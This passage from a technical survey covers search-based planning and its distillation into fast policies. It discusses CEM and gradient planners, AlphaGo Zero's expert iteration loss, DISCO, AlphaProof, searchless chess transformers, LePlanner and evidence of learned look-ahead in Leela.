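Correcting ranking errors requires better information about the world. In a separate experiment with a walking and a running robot, Cai and colleagues replaced the elites in CEM's first round with the action sequences that did best in the simulator, then ran the later rounds with the learned model as usual. The true cost of the final plan fell in all 12 cases. A real robot can't do this, because it would have to execute every candidate first.

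Gradients save time only if the world model is large. Agrawal and colleagues' gradient planner took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes per plan on PushT, while CEM took between a few minutes and more than half an hour. DINO-WM is so large that evaluating 300 action sequences takes much longer than evaluating one. With the small TD-MPC2 models, extra sequences take almost no extra time, but gradient updates must run one after another. Cai and colleagues measured 8 milliseconds per decision for CEM and 41 milliseconds for the version with gradients.

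Sampling is the safer first choice for short plans with few action dimensions, especially if the model is small. Wang and colleagues found that even with straightened features, CEM succeeded more often than gradient descent, though it took much longer. Gradient descent is worth trying when the model is large, the horizon is long or the body has dozens of joints, preferably with a model trained to have a smooth loss.

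Starting from good plans and making only a few updates also helps. Liu and colleagues' own planner gets action sequences from a network trained on recorded runs, improves them slightly by gradient descent, and uses the world model to choose one. A penalty on the distance from the original sequence keeps the updates small. In the four-legged robot's maze, success was 84.0% with no updates, 94.7% with two and 90.7% with twenty. Across three world models, the planner with five updates succeeded in 89.1% of trials, compared with 67.6% for the long gradient search, and used about a twenty-sixth of the computation.

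*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) replaces the fixed update rule with a learned one that takes the predicted value and the action gradient as input at every step. With either kind of rule, the number of updates should depend on how well the plans perform when executed, because the predicted cost usually keeps falling after actual performance has stopped improving.

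## Training a fast policy to imitate the search

When a policy distilled from a search also guides the next search, the two can improve each other. How well this works depends on what the policy copies.

### What the first AlphaGo learned from

The original AlphaGo combined a policy with search but did not train the policy to imitate the search. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted 57.0% of the moves correctly in positions held back from training. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself and learned by *policy gradient*, which makes moves from won games more probable and moves from lost games less probable. The copy beat the original network in more than 80% of their games.

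Search was added only after this training, and it worked better with the weaker, human-trained network as its prior. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while policy gradients concentrate on the single best one. The stronger network was still useful because its games against itself provided the training data for the value network.

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It started from random weights, used no human games, and trained its policy on the output of its own search. Anthony, Tian and Barber independently developed the same method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) and called it expert iteration. Guo and colleagues had already trained a network to copy MCTS in Atari games in 2014, but their search never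 used the network, so training did not make the search stronger.

### One round of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero has a single network that outputs both move probabilities and a value. One round of training works as follows:

1. Play. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations before each move. It draws the first 30 moves of each game in proportion to the visit counts, so that the games differ, and then always plays the most visited move.
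2. Record. For every position, the program saves the visit proportions at the root, $\pi$. When the game ends, it adds the result $z$, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
3. Train. The program adjusts the network on positions from the latest 500,000 games. The network's probabilities move towards $\pi$ and its value towards $z$.
4. Compare. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one and replaces it if it wins more than 55%.

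The steps run in parallel. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture on human games. That network predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player after less than 24 hours of training.

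AlphaZero (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*) used the same method without the fourth step, the comparison. It kept one network, trained it continually, and always used the latest version to generate games. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. The comparison step was evidently not essential, although it does protect against generating data with a network that has got worse.

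Most of the computation goes into the search. AlphaZero generated games on 5,000 processors and trained the network on 64 newer ones.

### The loss, term by term

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero minimise the same loss for each position:

$$l = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term trains the value. If the network predicted $v$ = 0.2 and the player went on to win, the error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. A single result is a noisy label, since a player can lose from a good position, but over many similar positions the network learns the average result. The games were played with search, so the value estimates how well the search would do from a position. The policy alone might do worse.

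The second term trains the policy. It is the cross-entropy between the visit proportions $\pi$ and the network's probabilities $p$, and it is lowest when the two match. In the example from the section on tree search, the network gave actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and eight simulations produced visit proportions of 0.375, 0.625 and 0. The term is then

$$-(0.375 \ln 0.6 + 0.625 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.94,$$

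and the lowest value it could reach with these visits is about 0.66. Its derivative with respect to the network's raw score for an action, before the scores become probabilities, is simply $p(a) - \pi(a)$. That gives 0.225 for A, −0.325 for B and 0.1 for C, so gradient descent raises the score of B and lowers the other two. It lowers C even though the search never tried it.

The third term penalises large network weights $\theta$, which discourages memorisation of individual positions. Its constant $c$ was 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero and is unrelated to the exploration constant of the search.

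### Why copying the search improves the policy

A policy trained by imitation is normally at best as good as its teacher. Here the teacher is the policy combined with a search, so the policy can improve as long as the search chooses better than the policy alone. In the three-action example, where the actions are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, sampling from the original policy gives an average value of 0.31. Sampling from the visit proportions gives 0.375 × 0.2 + 0.625 × 0.5, or about 0.39.

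An improvement at single decisions also carries over to whole games. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the average result of following a policy $\pi$ from state $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ the average result of taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards. Suppose a new policy $\pi'$ satisfies

$$\sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a) \;\ge\; V^\pi(s)$$

in every state. Using the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards is then never worse than using the old one throughout. The same argument applies at the second step, the third and so on, so using the new policy throughout is never worse either. This is the policy improvement theorem, and alternating between evaluating a policy and improving it in this way is *policy iteration*. AlphaGo Zero does both approximately. The search improves the policy, and the results of the games train the value function to evaluate the improved version.

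The theorem assumes correct values and a network that reproduces its targets perfectly, but neither assumption holds in practice. A search with few simulations can also choose worse than the policy alone, as a counterexample by Danihelka and colleagues shows. Anthony and colleagues point out that progress in each round depends on the gap between the policy and the search, and on how much of that gap remains after training. A much stronger search therefore helps only if the network can learn to imitate it.

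### Expert iteration on Hex

Anthony and colleagues tested their version on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells, each trying to connect two opposite edges of the board. They used a 9 × 9 board and began with an MCTS that had no neural network and ran 10,000 simulations per move.

Their first experiment compared two training targets. One network learned only the move that the search chose, and the other learned the proportion of visits that the search gave each move. Their error rates in predicting the search's move were similar, at 47.0% and 47.7%, but the second network was 50 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to winning about 57% of games against the first. If two moves get 5,100 and 4,900 visits, training on the chosen move alone treats the other as wrong, while the visit proportions show that the two are nearly equal. The network can then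 concentrate on positions where the choice matters.

The next step was to use the trained network as a prior. This doubled the time per search, but the guided search won 97% of its games against plain MCTS. Plain MCTS with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against plain MCTS with the original number, so the prior was a far better use of the extra time.

Anthony and colleagues then repeated the loop. The latest policy played games against itself, the search labelled positions from these games, and a new policy learned from the labels. Over five runs, this produced stronger policies than the policy-gradient method from the 2016 AlphaGo, for the same number of network evaluations. They later added a value network and trained it on games played by the policy alone, because games played with search would have taken too much computation. AlphaGo Zero, with roughly 100,000 times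 as much computation for training, could use the more accurate labels from games played with search.

The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former Computer Olympiad champion, when both ran 10,000 simulations. It won 59.3% when MoHex ran 100,000, and 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds per move, more than six times as long as the final program took. MoHex 2.0 was considerably stronger than 1.0 but unavailable for testing, so Anthony and colleagues claim only that their program is competitive with the best Hex programs.

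### What the visit counts approximate

Visit counts may seem an arbitrary training target, since they are a record of where the search spent its time. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, show that they approximate the solution of a well-defined problem:

$$\bar\pi = \arg\max_y \Big[\sum_a Q(a)\,y(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{y(a)}\Big], \qquad \lambda = c\,\frac{\sqrt N}{|A| + N}.$$

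Here $y$ is any set of probabilities over the actions, $P$ is the prior, $|A|$ is the number of actions, $N$ is the number of simulations and $c$ is the exploration constant. The first sum is the average value of an action drawn from $y$. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that penalises moving away from the prior, and its weight $\lambda$ shrinks as the search runs more simulations.

The connection comes from the selection rule. Grill and colleagues count one extra visit for every action, to avoid dividing by zero, and prove that the rule always picks the action whose next visit would increase this objective fastest. The chosen action's share of the visits is never above its share in the exact solution, so each visit tends to go to an action that has had too few. If the values stayed fixed during the search, no action's share after $N$ simulations would be more than $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$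 from its share in the exact solution. With three actions, that limit is 0.18 after eight simulations and 0.0025 after 800.

The exact solution is

$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda\,P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-action example, $\lambda$ is 1.25 × √8 / 11, about 0.321. The result depends on the value assigned to C, which the search never visited. Its true value is 0.4, but the search in the example gives unvisited actions a $Q$ of 0.

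| | A | B | C | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.310 |
| Visit proportions | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.388 |
| Exact solution, with $Q$ = 0 for C | 0.405 | 0.547 | 0.048 | 0.374 |
| Exact solution, with $Q$ = 0.4 for C | 0.391 | 0.499 | 0.110 | 0.372 |

In the last column, which uses the true values, the visit proportions do slightly better than either exact solution. They are fine for choosing the next action, but they cause a problem in the next search. A policy that learned them perfectly would give C a probability of 0, so C would get no exploration bonus, and the search would never reach it, however many simulations it ran. The exact solution can't produce a zero, because the penalty becomes infinite as the probability of any action with a nonzero prior approaches zero. Even with the pessimistic $Q$ of 0, C keeps about half of its prior probability.

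In practice, two things make this less of a problem. Random noise makes up a quarter of AlphaGo Zero's prior at the root, so C may still get a visit. The network also learns from many similar positions, and the search may have visited C in some of them.

With more simulations, the difference between the targets nearly disappears. After 800 simulations, $\lambda$ has fallen to 0.044 and the search has long since visited C, so the exact solution is about 0.08, 0.88 and 0.04. The visit fractions can match these values closely, whereas after eight simulations they can only be multiples of one eighth.

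Experiments with a scaled-down MuZero fit this pattern. On Ms. Pac-Man, Grill and colleagues used the exact solution for choosing actions, searching and training. With five simulations per move, this version did much better than the original, mainly because of the training target. With 50 simulations, changing the target made no noticeable difference, and the small remaining gain came from using the exact solution inside the search, where deeper nodes still have few visits. The exact target is therefore most useful when the search has fewer simulations than actions, or not many more.

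The formula also shows when the loop stops improving the policy. The exact solution equals the prior only if the search finds the same $Q$ for every action with nonzero prior probability.

### Copying a planner with continuous actions

CEM, MPPI and gradient planners return a sequence of numerical actions rather than visit counts. The obvious way to distil them is to train a policy to output the planner's first action, or first few, using squared error as the loss.

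Training the policy with squared error works badly when there are two good plans, as does taking the mean of CEM's elites. If the planner goes around the block on the left (−1) half the time and on the right (+1) otherwise, a policy that always goes left has an average squared error of (0 + 4) / 2 = 2. A policy that outputs 0 drives the pusher into the block but has an error of 1, so training pushes the policy towards 0. CEM can search again at the next step, whereas the trained policy keeps the mistake.

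The test error may not reveal this averaging. In *PlayPolicy*, He, Dou and colleagues (2026) trained two policies on recordings of a person playing with a cube through a robot hand. One was deterministic, and the other was a diffusion policy, which can produce different actions in the same situation. Their errors on held-out recordings were close, at 0.192 and 0.181. But when the hand ran on its own, the diffusion policy turned the cube more than twice as fast and covered 84.2% of the possible transitions between orientations, compared with 55.4% for the deterministic policy. He and colleagues consider this consistent with averaging. The teacher was a person instead of a planner, but the loss has the same weakness in both cases.

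A policy can represent both routes if it outputs a distribution with several peaks. A diffusion policy can do this, as can a policy that assigns a separate probability to each interval of an action's range. A policy that draws a new action at every step could still start left and then switch to the right. Predicting a short series of actions at once makes this less likely. Making the planner itself more consistent, for instance with warm starts, should also help by keeping it from changing sides between nearly identical states.

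The choice of training states also matters. A policy trained only on the planner's own runs has no examples of recovering from mistakes the planner never makes. Anthony and colleagues avoided this by letting the policy play and using the search only to label the positions the policy reached. The same method works for robots, where the policy controls the robot while the planner computes the action it would have chosen.

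### Which steps to copy

Saha, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions*, found some evidence against copying only the plans that succeed, even though most of the plans that a search considers fail. Their system, DISCO, trains a robot arm to pack objects into a shelf or stack them. It starts with a policy that has learned only to pick up and place single objects. MCTS combines these steps into longer plans, using a physics simulator instead of a learned world model. The more often the search visits a node, the more branches it gives that node.

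Saha and colleagues trained one policy on every step the arm could physically carry out, whether or not the plan succeeded, and another only on steps from successful plans. Later searches succeeded in 52.8% of cases with the first policy as a prior and in 32.3% with the second. The reported spreads are very wide (±38.9 and ±24.9 points), so the difference could be due to chance. The first policy also had more training examples (8,655 compared with 1,868), which may explain part of any real difference.

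The policy can learn from failed plans because it doesn't have to choose between actions. It proposes placements that the arm can execute, and a separate value function ranks them. DISCO trains the value function to predict the share of branches continuing from a placement that end in success. If three of four branches end with a full shelf, the target is 0.75. A branch that fails because the last object doesn't fit can still contain several sensible placements, and copying it keeps the proposals varied. The 2016 AlphaGo also did better with a weaker but more varied prior.

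After training, the robot samples several actions from the policy and executes the one with the highest value, without search or a simulator. It solved 80.0% of 15 new shelf-packing tasks this way, compared with 6.7% when Saha and colleagues generated the training plans by beam search instead of MCTS, and 13.3% when they used MPPI. Their beam search ranked plans only by progress so far, which may partly explain its poor result. Two rounds of distillation also raised the policy's success rate when used without the value function from 13.3% to 46.7%.

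A policy that has to act without any such ranking should not be trained to copy every feasible step, because it would learn to make bad placements as readily as good ones. Its training targets should give more weight to the steps that the search rated higher, as visit counts do.

### Distillation inside a learned model

DISCO needs a simulator for training, but He et al. distil a planner using only a learned world model. Their robot hand first plays with the cube on its own to collect data for training the model. To turn the cube to a requested orientation, an MPC planner samples 1,024 action sequences from the play policy, predicts 50 steps of each, and selects the one that comes closest to the goal. It executes 25 steps before planning again.

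For distillation, He and colleagues paired each of about 54,000 recorded states with 24 goals. For each pair, the planner chose an action sequence by predicting outcomes with the world model. This gave them 1.3 million training examples without having to move the hand again. They then trained a new policy to produce the chosen actions directly from the recent observations and the goal.

The table shows how often each method brought the cube within a given angle of its goal, in 128 trials in a physics simulator. Every goal was more than 90 degrees from the starting orientation. The baseline learned from the same recorded play, with the orientation the cube happened to reach relabelled as the goal.

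| Method | Within 23° | Within 34° | Within 46° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled play, no planner | 25.8% | 53.9% | 71.9% |
| Distilled policy | 40.6% | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| MPC planner | 72.7% | 91.4% | 96.1% |

The distilled policy took 21.8 milliseconds per decision and the planner 133.6, about six times as long. The policy kept most of the planner's success at loose tolerances but only a little over half of it at tight ones. The planner's labels clearly help, since the baseline learned from the same experience and did worse at every angle.

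He and colleagues describe this as a preliminary study, and they distil only once. The planner keeps taking its proposals from the play policy, so the distilled policy never improves the search. Labels produced inside a learned model also carry a risk that AlphaGo Zero's labels do not. If the planner selects an adversarial plan, the policy learns to imitate it, and the training data contain no real outcomes that could correct the error.

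### Language models and proof search

The loop has also worked in mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, searches for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A state is what remains to be proved, and an action is a line of Lean code proposed by a language model. Lean computes the next state exactly or rejects the line, so the search needs no learned world model. AlphaProof trains the language model on each proof it finds, which makes the next search stronger.

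At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, after people had translated them into Lean. It ran the same loop during the competition, generating variations of each problem and learning from proofs of those variations until it could solve the original. Some solutions took up to three days.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had less success with ordinary text. Its paper on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, lists MCTS among its failed attempts. The researchers divided answers into steps, searched over the steps using a value model, and trained both the language model and the value model on the results. The first main difficulty they report is that text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, and when they limited the number per node, the search got stuck in local optima. The second is that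 the quality of each step depended on the value model, which was hard to train well. They concluded that MCTS can improve a trained model's answers, but that repeatedly improving the model through its own searches remains a major challenge.

DeepSeek-R1 instead learned mainly by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers. One stage of its training resembled expert iteration without a tree. The researchers sampled several answers to each question, kept the correct ones, and trained the model on them. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, eight attempts include a correct answer 83% of the time, so the selected answers are much better than a typical one. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, eight attempts include a correct answer less than 1% of the time. A tree search could help with these harder problems by building on promising partial answers,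 but only with a value model that scores partial answers accurately.

As of 2026, the evidence for repeatedly distilling a tree search is still strongest where a program can compute the result of each step exactly, as in Go or Lean. It is harder to judge how much the strongest language models rely on this method, because their developers publish few training details.

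## What the fast policy can do without search

Acting on the distilled policy without search would make a system much faster. Depending on the task, the system would lose anywhere from almost none to nearly all of its strength.

### Ratings with and without search

In 2017, Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo when it searched for five seconds per move. This version had a larger network than the one that beat the Lee Sedol version, and it had trained for 40 days instead of three. When the same network simply played its most probable move, it rated 3,055. On the Elo scale, a player rated $D$ points below an opponent has an expected score of

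$$\frac{1}{1+10^{D/400}}$$

per game, with a draw counting as half a win. A difference of 2,130 points comes to about one win in 211,000 games. Nobody has played that many games, and the formula may well be inaccurate at such extremes, but the full program would clearly win practically every game.

AlphaGo Zero's policy was still a strong player without search. Based on their ratings, it would score about 37% against the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which was rated 3,144 with search and beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0.

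Chess programs show smaller differences between playing with and without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) rated AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, with 400 simulations per move and with none. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports ratings for a program trained with limited computing power, and *CHSM8* (2026) reports ratings for ChessLFM, a recent chess model.

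| System | Search per move | Rating without search | Rating with search | Expected score of the policy against the full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 5 seconds | 3,055 | 5,185 | 0.0005% |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 400 simulations | 1,777 | 2,470 | 1.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2,292 | 2,858 | 3.7% |
| Self-play program from 2026 (chess) | 100,000 simulations | 1,658 | 3,251 | 0.01% |
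| ChessLFM | 0.76 seconds | 1,687 | 2,001 | 14% |

Most of these ratings come from different groups of opponents, so only the gaps are roughly comparable between rows. The gap grows with the amount of search, but with diminishing returns. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, going from 10,000 to 100,000 simulations added only 137 points of the 1,593-point gap. Search can also make up for a smaller network. A much smaller network distilled from the same program was rated 2,697 with 10,000 simulations, over 1,000 points more than the large network without search.

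### MuZero with parts of its search removed

MuZero uses search to compute the policy's training targets, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions afterwards. Hamrick and colleagues removed each of these uses separately on eight tasks. Five were games: Ms. Pacman and Hero on Atari, Minipacman (a simplified Pacman with randomly generated mazes), Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets) and Go on a 9 × 9 board. The other three were simulated control tasks: balancing a double pendulum upright (Acrobot), making a cheetah run and making a humanoid stand. Scores run from 0 for an untrained policy to 100 for full MuZero.

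The simplest variant looked one step ahead to compute its targets and took all its actions directly from the policy. Its median score was 46.7. The variants in the next table used full search during training to compute targets, choose actions, or both, but none used it in the final test.

| Task | Search for targets | Search for training actions | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
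| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| 9 × 9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

The variant in the last column trains in the same way as full MuZero, so search at decision time accounts for only the last 9.7 points of the median. Search matters much more in Go and Acrobot. The policy alone won 40% of its Go games against Pachi, a program at strong amateur level, while full MuZero won 72%. On Acrobot, the policy scored 203 and full MuZero 620. The policy sampled its actions from its probabilities, so always taking the most probable action might have narrowed these gaps.

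During training, search can compute better targets, which teach the policy more from the same experience, and choose better actions, which lead to states the policy would seldom reach by itself. In Acrobot, which rewards the agent only when the pendulum is upright, an agent that used search only to compute targets received no reward. The model was part of the problem, because this variant did receive rewards once Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to reconstruct observations.

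Adding more search to a finished system helped little. On the seven tasks other than Go, full MuZero scored 7.4 points higher than the policy alone, but increasing the search to 625 simulations lowered the median by 4.7 points. When the search used the exact simulator instead of the learned model, larger searches typically raised the score by only about 2 points. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the simulator contains information the player can't see, such as when the ghosts stop being edible.

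The search used in training seldom had to be deep. Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree's depth to between one and five steps, or left it unlimited, and then tested the resulting policy without search. Training with a two-step tree produced a reasonable policy even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees still helped in those two games, in Ms. Pacman and on Acrobot, but they made the policy worse in Minipacman. After the first step of the search, sampling actions from the policy worked as well as MuZero's selection rule on every task except Go. Independent rollouts can therefore often replace the tree, and they are much easier to run in parallel.

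The search needs a policy to guide it. When Hamrick and colleagues switched to breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of the policy, performance fell sharply even with the exact simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations try each action once, and the agent then takes the one with the highest value. This did much worse than the policy alone, probably because the value function is inaccurate in states the policy rarely visits.

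Agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes also gained very little from search with the learned model when tested in new mazes, and their scores dropped sharply when the search used more than 125 simulations. Search with the exact simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but scores still levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the test task. An accurate model is of limited use if the policy and value function that guide the search don't generalise.

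Later results suggest that a policy can replace search mainly where an approximately right action is good enough. For example, the policy that He and colleagues distilled for a robot hand came close to its planner's performance only when tolerances were loose. In chess, where one wrong move can lose the game and the rules give exact predictions, search still adds hundreds of rating points. Since training with search produces both a policy and a planner, the simplest way to decide whether to keep search is to test the finished system with and without it, in familiar and unfamiliar situations.

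### Chess without search

In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues tested how closely a large network can approximate a strong search program. They collected 10 million human games from the online chess server Lichess. The chess program Stockfish 16 spent a twentieth of a second evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken a single processor 8,864 days. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict the chance of winning after a given move. To play, it evaluates all the legal moves, usually around 30, and picks the best without computing any later position.

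The network had a blitz chess rating of 2,895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but 2,299 against other programs. Stockfish, with the same time limit it had as the network's teacher, was rated 2,713 against programs. At those ratings, the network would be expected to score about 8% against it. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the network's lower rating against programs: humans tend to resign lost positions, programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely, and ratings from the two groups may not be comparable. Memorisation can't explain the network's strength, because the network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of the 10,000 began from a position in its training data.

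The network fails in several kinds of position:

- It can't detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which is a draw, because its input contains only the current board.
- In easily won positions, many moves have a predicted chance of winning close to 100%. The network may then switch between winning plans without finishing any of them.
- It sometimes misses a tactical reply. According to the chess masters who reviewed its games, a single blunder of this kind explains most of its losses to programs.
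- In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, a smaller version of the network fell from 2,054 to 1,539 against programs.

Ruoss and colleagues worked around the first two problems with extra rules. If the network gave each of its five best moves a chance of winning above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played the one Stockfish rated highest. The published ratings therefore include a small amount of help from search.

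In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) looked more closely at unfamiliar positions. They trained a network of the same size to predict Stockfish's best move and played it against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in normal chess and fifth in Chess960. On Lichess, where many of its opponents were human, its rating was about the same in both games (1,550 and 1,571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because humans also rely on memorised openings, while Stockfish searches the same way in either game. Even in Chess960, 99.4% of the network's moves were legal.

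The training target also made a large difference. Ruoss and colleagues trained three smaller networks on 40 million examples each. The two that learned to evaluate positions or moves rated about 250 points higher than the one that learned only which move Stockfish chose. Giving Stockfish ten times as long per evaluation did not improve the student network's results on puzzles, so the limit was evidently how much the student could learn, rather than the quality of Stockfish's evaluations.

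Later networks have become more efficient. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a network on games that an earlier Leela network had played with search. It reached a rating of 2,347 with a single evaluation per move, slightly above the 2,299 of Ruoss and colleagues' network, with about a thirtieth of the computation. Most of the saving comes from evaluating only the current position instead of every legal move. The network's design also helped, because it lets the network learn how squares relate in chess, where two distant squares on the same diagonal can matter more to each other than neighbours. In tests with a small version, this design improved move prediction by slightly more than doubling the network's size would. A better network can also replace a small amount of search. With one pass per move, the three models in *CHSM8* match or slightly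 outperform ChessLFM with its search.

*Chessformer* (2026) describes a 191-million-parameter network distilled from Leela that plays well without search. Leela's developers use networks of this type to make the search stronger, and the paper reports that full Leela programs with such networks finished ahead of Stockfish in several elite computer tournaments.

Dropping the search saves less time if it requires a larger network. Ruoss and colleagues measured 57 milliseconds per move for their largest network. Leela with 400 simulations took 116 milliseconds and rated 559 points higher. Leela's policy alone took 4 milliseconds and was about as strong as the large network.

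Copying a search may also be the wrong goal for a policy that has to play without one, as *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) argues. A sacrifice that wins only if the next five moves are all correct is a good choice for a program that will search before each of those moves. A policy playing without search may miss one of them, so a less ambitious move could be better.

### A learned replacement for search

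A robot has a further option, which is to keep the world model but replace the search with a network that has learned to improve plans. Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) do this in *LePlanner*, using the world model LeWM with its weights frozen. Their controller works as follows:

1. Propose a plan of five blocks, each with five actions, based on recent images and the goal image.
2. Predict the state after each block with the world model.
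3. Feed the plan, the predicted states and their distances from the goal into a network that outputs a correction to the whole plan.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been three corrections, then roll out the final plan once more.

This takes four rollouts of five predictions, or 20 model calls, compared with 45,000 for CEM. The controller is trained by gradient descent to minimise the predicted distance to the goal, not to imitate a planner or the recorded actions. Training uses the recordings only for start and goal images and to penalise actions unlike any in the data.

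The next table gives success rates over 50 trials per task. The robot executed either one block or all five before replanning.

| Task | Success, one block | Success, five blocks | Speed-up over CEM, one block | Speed-up over CEM, five blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 100% | 100% | 49× | 17× |
| PushT | 94% | 88% | 36× | 7× |
| Reacher | 100% | 100% | 18× | 4× |
| Cube | 82% | 92% | 9× | 3× |

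The paper's headline success rate on PushT is 98%, but this comes from the best of eleven sets of trials, and the average across all eleven was 94.5%. The evidence that the policy is faster than CEM is stronger than the evidence that it succeeds more often. On PushT, CEM succeeded in 34% of trials when it replanned after every block and in 90% when it executed the whole plan, so the two methods differ by only two trials out of 50 when each uses its best schedule.

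An earlier version of the controller had an instructive fault. It succeeded in 88% of PushT trials when it executed whole plans, but in only 52% when it replanned after every block. Its training had rewarded it for being at the goal at the end of the fifth block, so it planned to arrive then even when the goal was one block away. Each replan postponed the arrival again. Bansal and colleagues fitted the distance from the goal after successive replans with

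$$D_{n+1} = c\,D_n + b,$$

which settles at $b/(1-c)$. With $c$ = 0.579 and $b$ = 0.041, the robot stopped making progress at a distance of about 0.097, apparently too far away to count as a success. They then changed the training to reward arrival after as many blocks as the recorded run had taken. This lowered the final distance to about 0.039 and raised success to 94%. Any policy trained on fixed-length plans could have the same fault if it replans more often in use.

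LePlanner can't use extra time on a hard problem. When Bansal and colleagues ran more corrections than in training, the predicted cost fell through the fifth correction and rose from the sixth onward. The method also depends on the world model's accuracy, and the tests covered only four simulated tasks.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A policy that plays well without search might only react to familiar patterns, or its layers might compute the consequences of future moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such computation in Leela's policy network. The network keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine the vectors for the squares involved in a future move.

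Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela's policy solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela's policy looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight move. The researchers tested this in three ways.

The first was *activation patching*. They made a small change to the position that affected the correct move, such as adding or removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the vector for one square from the altered run into the original run. Doing this for the square of the third move (h4 in the example) in the tenth layer reduced the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Outside the squares involved in the first move, the third move or the alteration, the square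 with the largest effect reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average. The information on the third move's square is therefore important for the choice of the first move, although patching doesn't show how the network uses it.

The second test traced how the information moves. One attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often transfers it from the third move's square to the first move's. Blocking only this connection lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. When Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads that could compute what the piece does after the third move, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles.

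The third test was a *probe*, a small model trained to read information from the network's activations. It identified the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights, so the probe isn't computing the answer by itself. Only the first two tests can show that the network uses this information.

The results apply to hard puzzles that the network solves, many of which involve sacrifices. They don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions, or whether it compares several lines of play as a search does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that it considers alternative lines and uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead varies a lot between positions.

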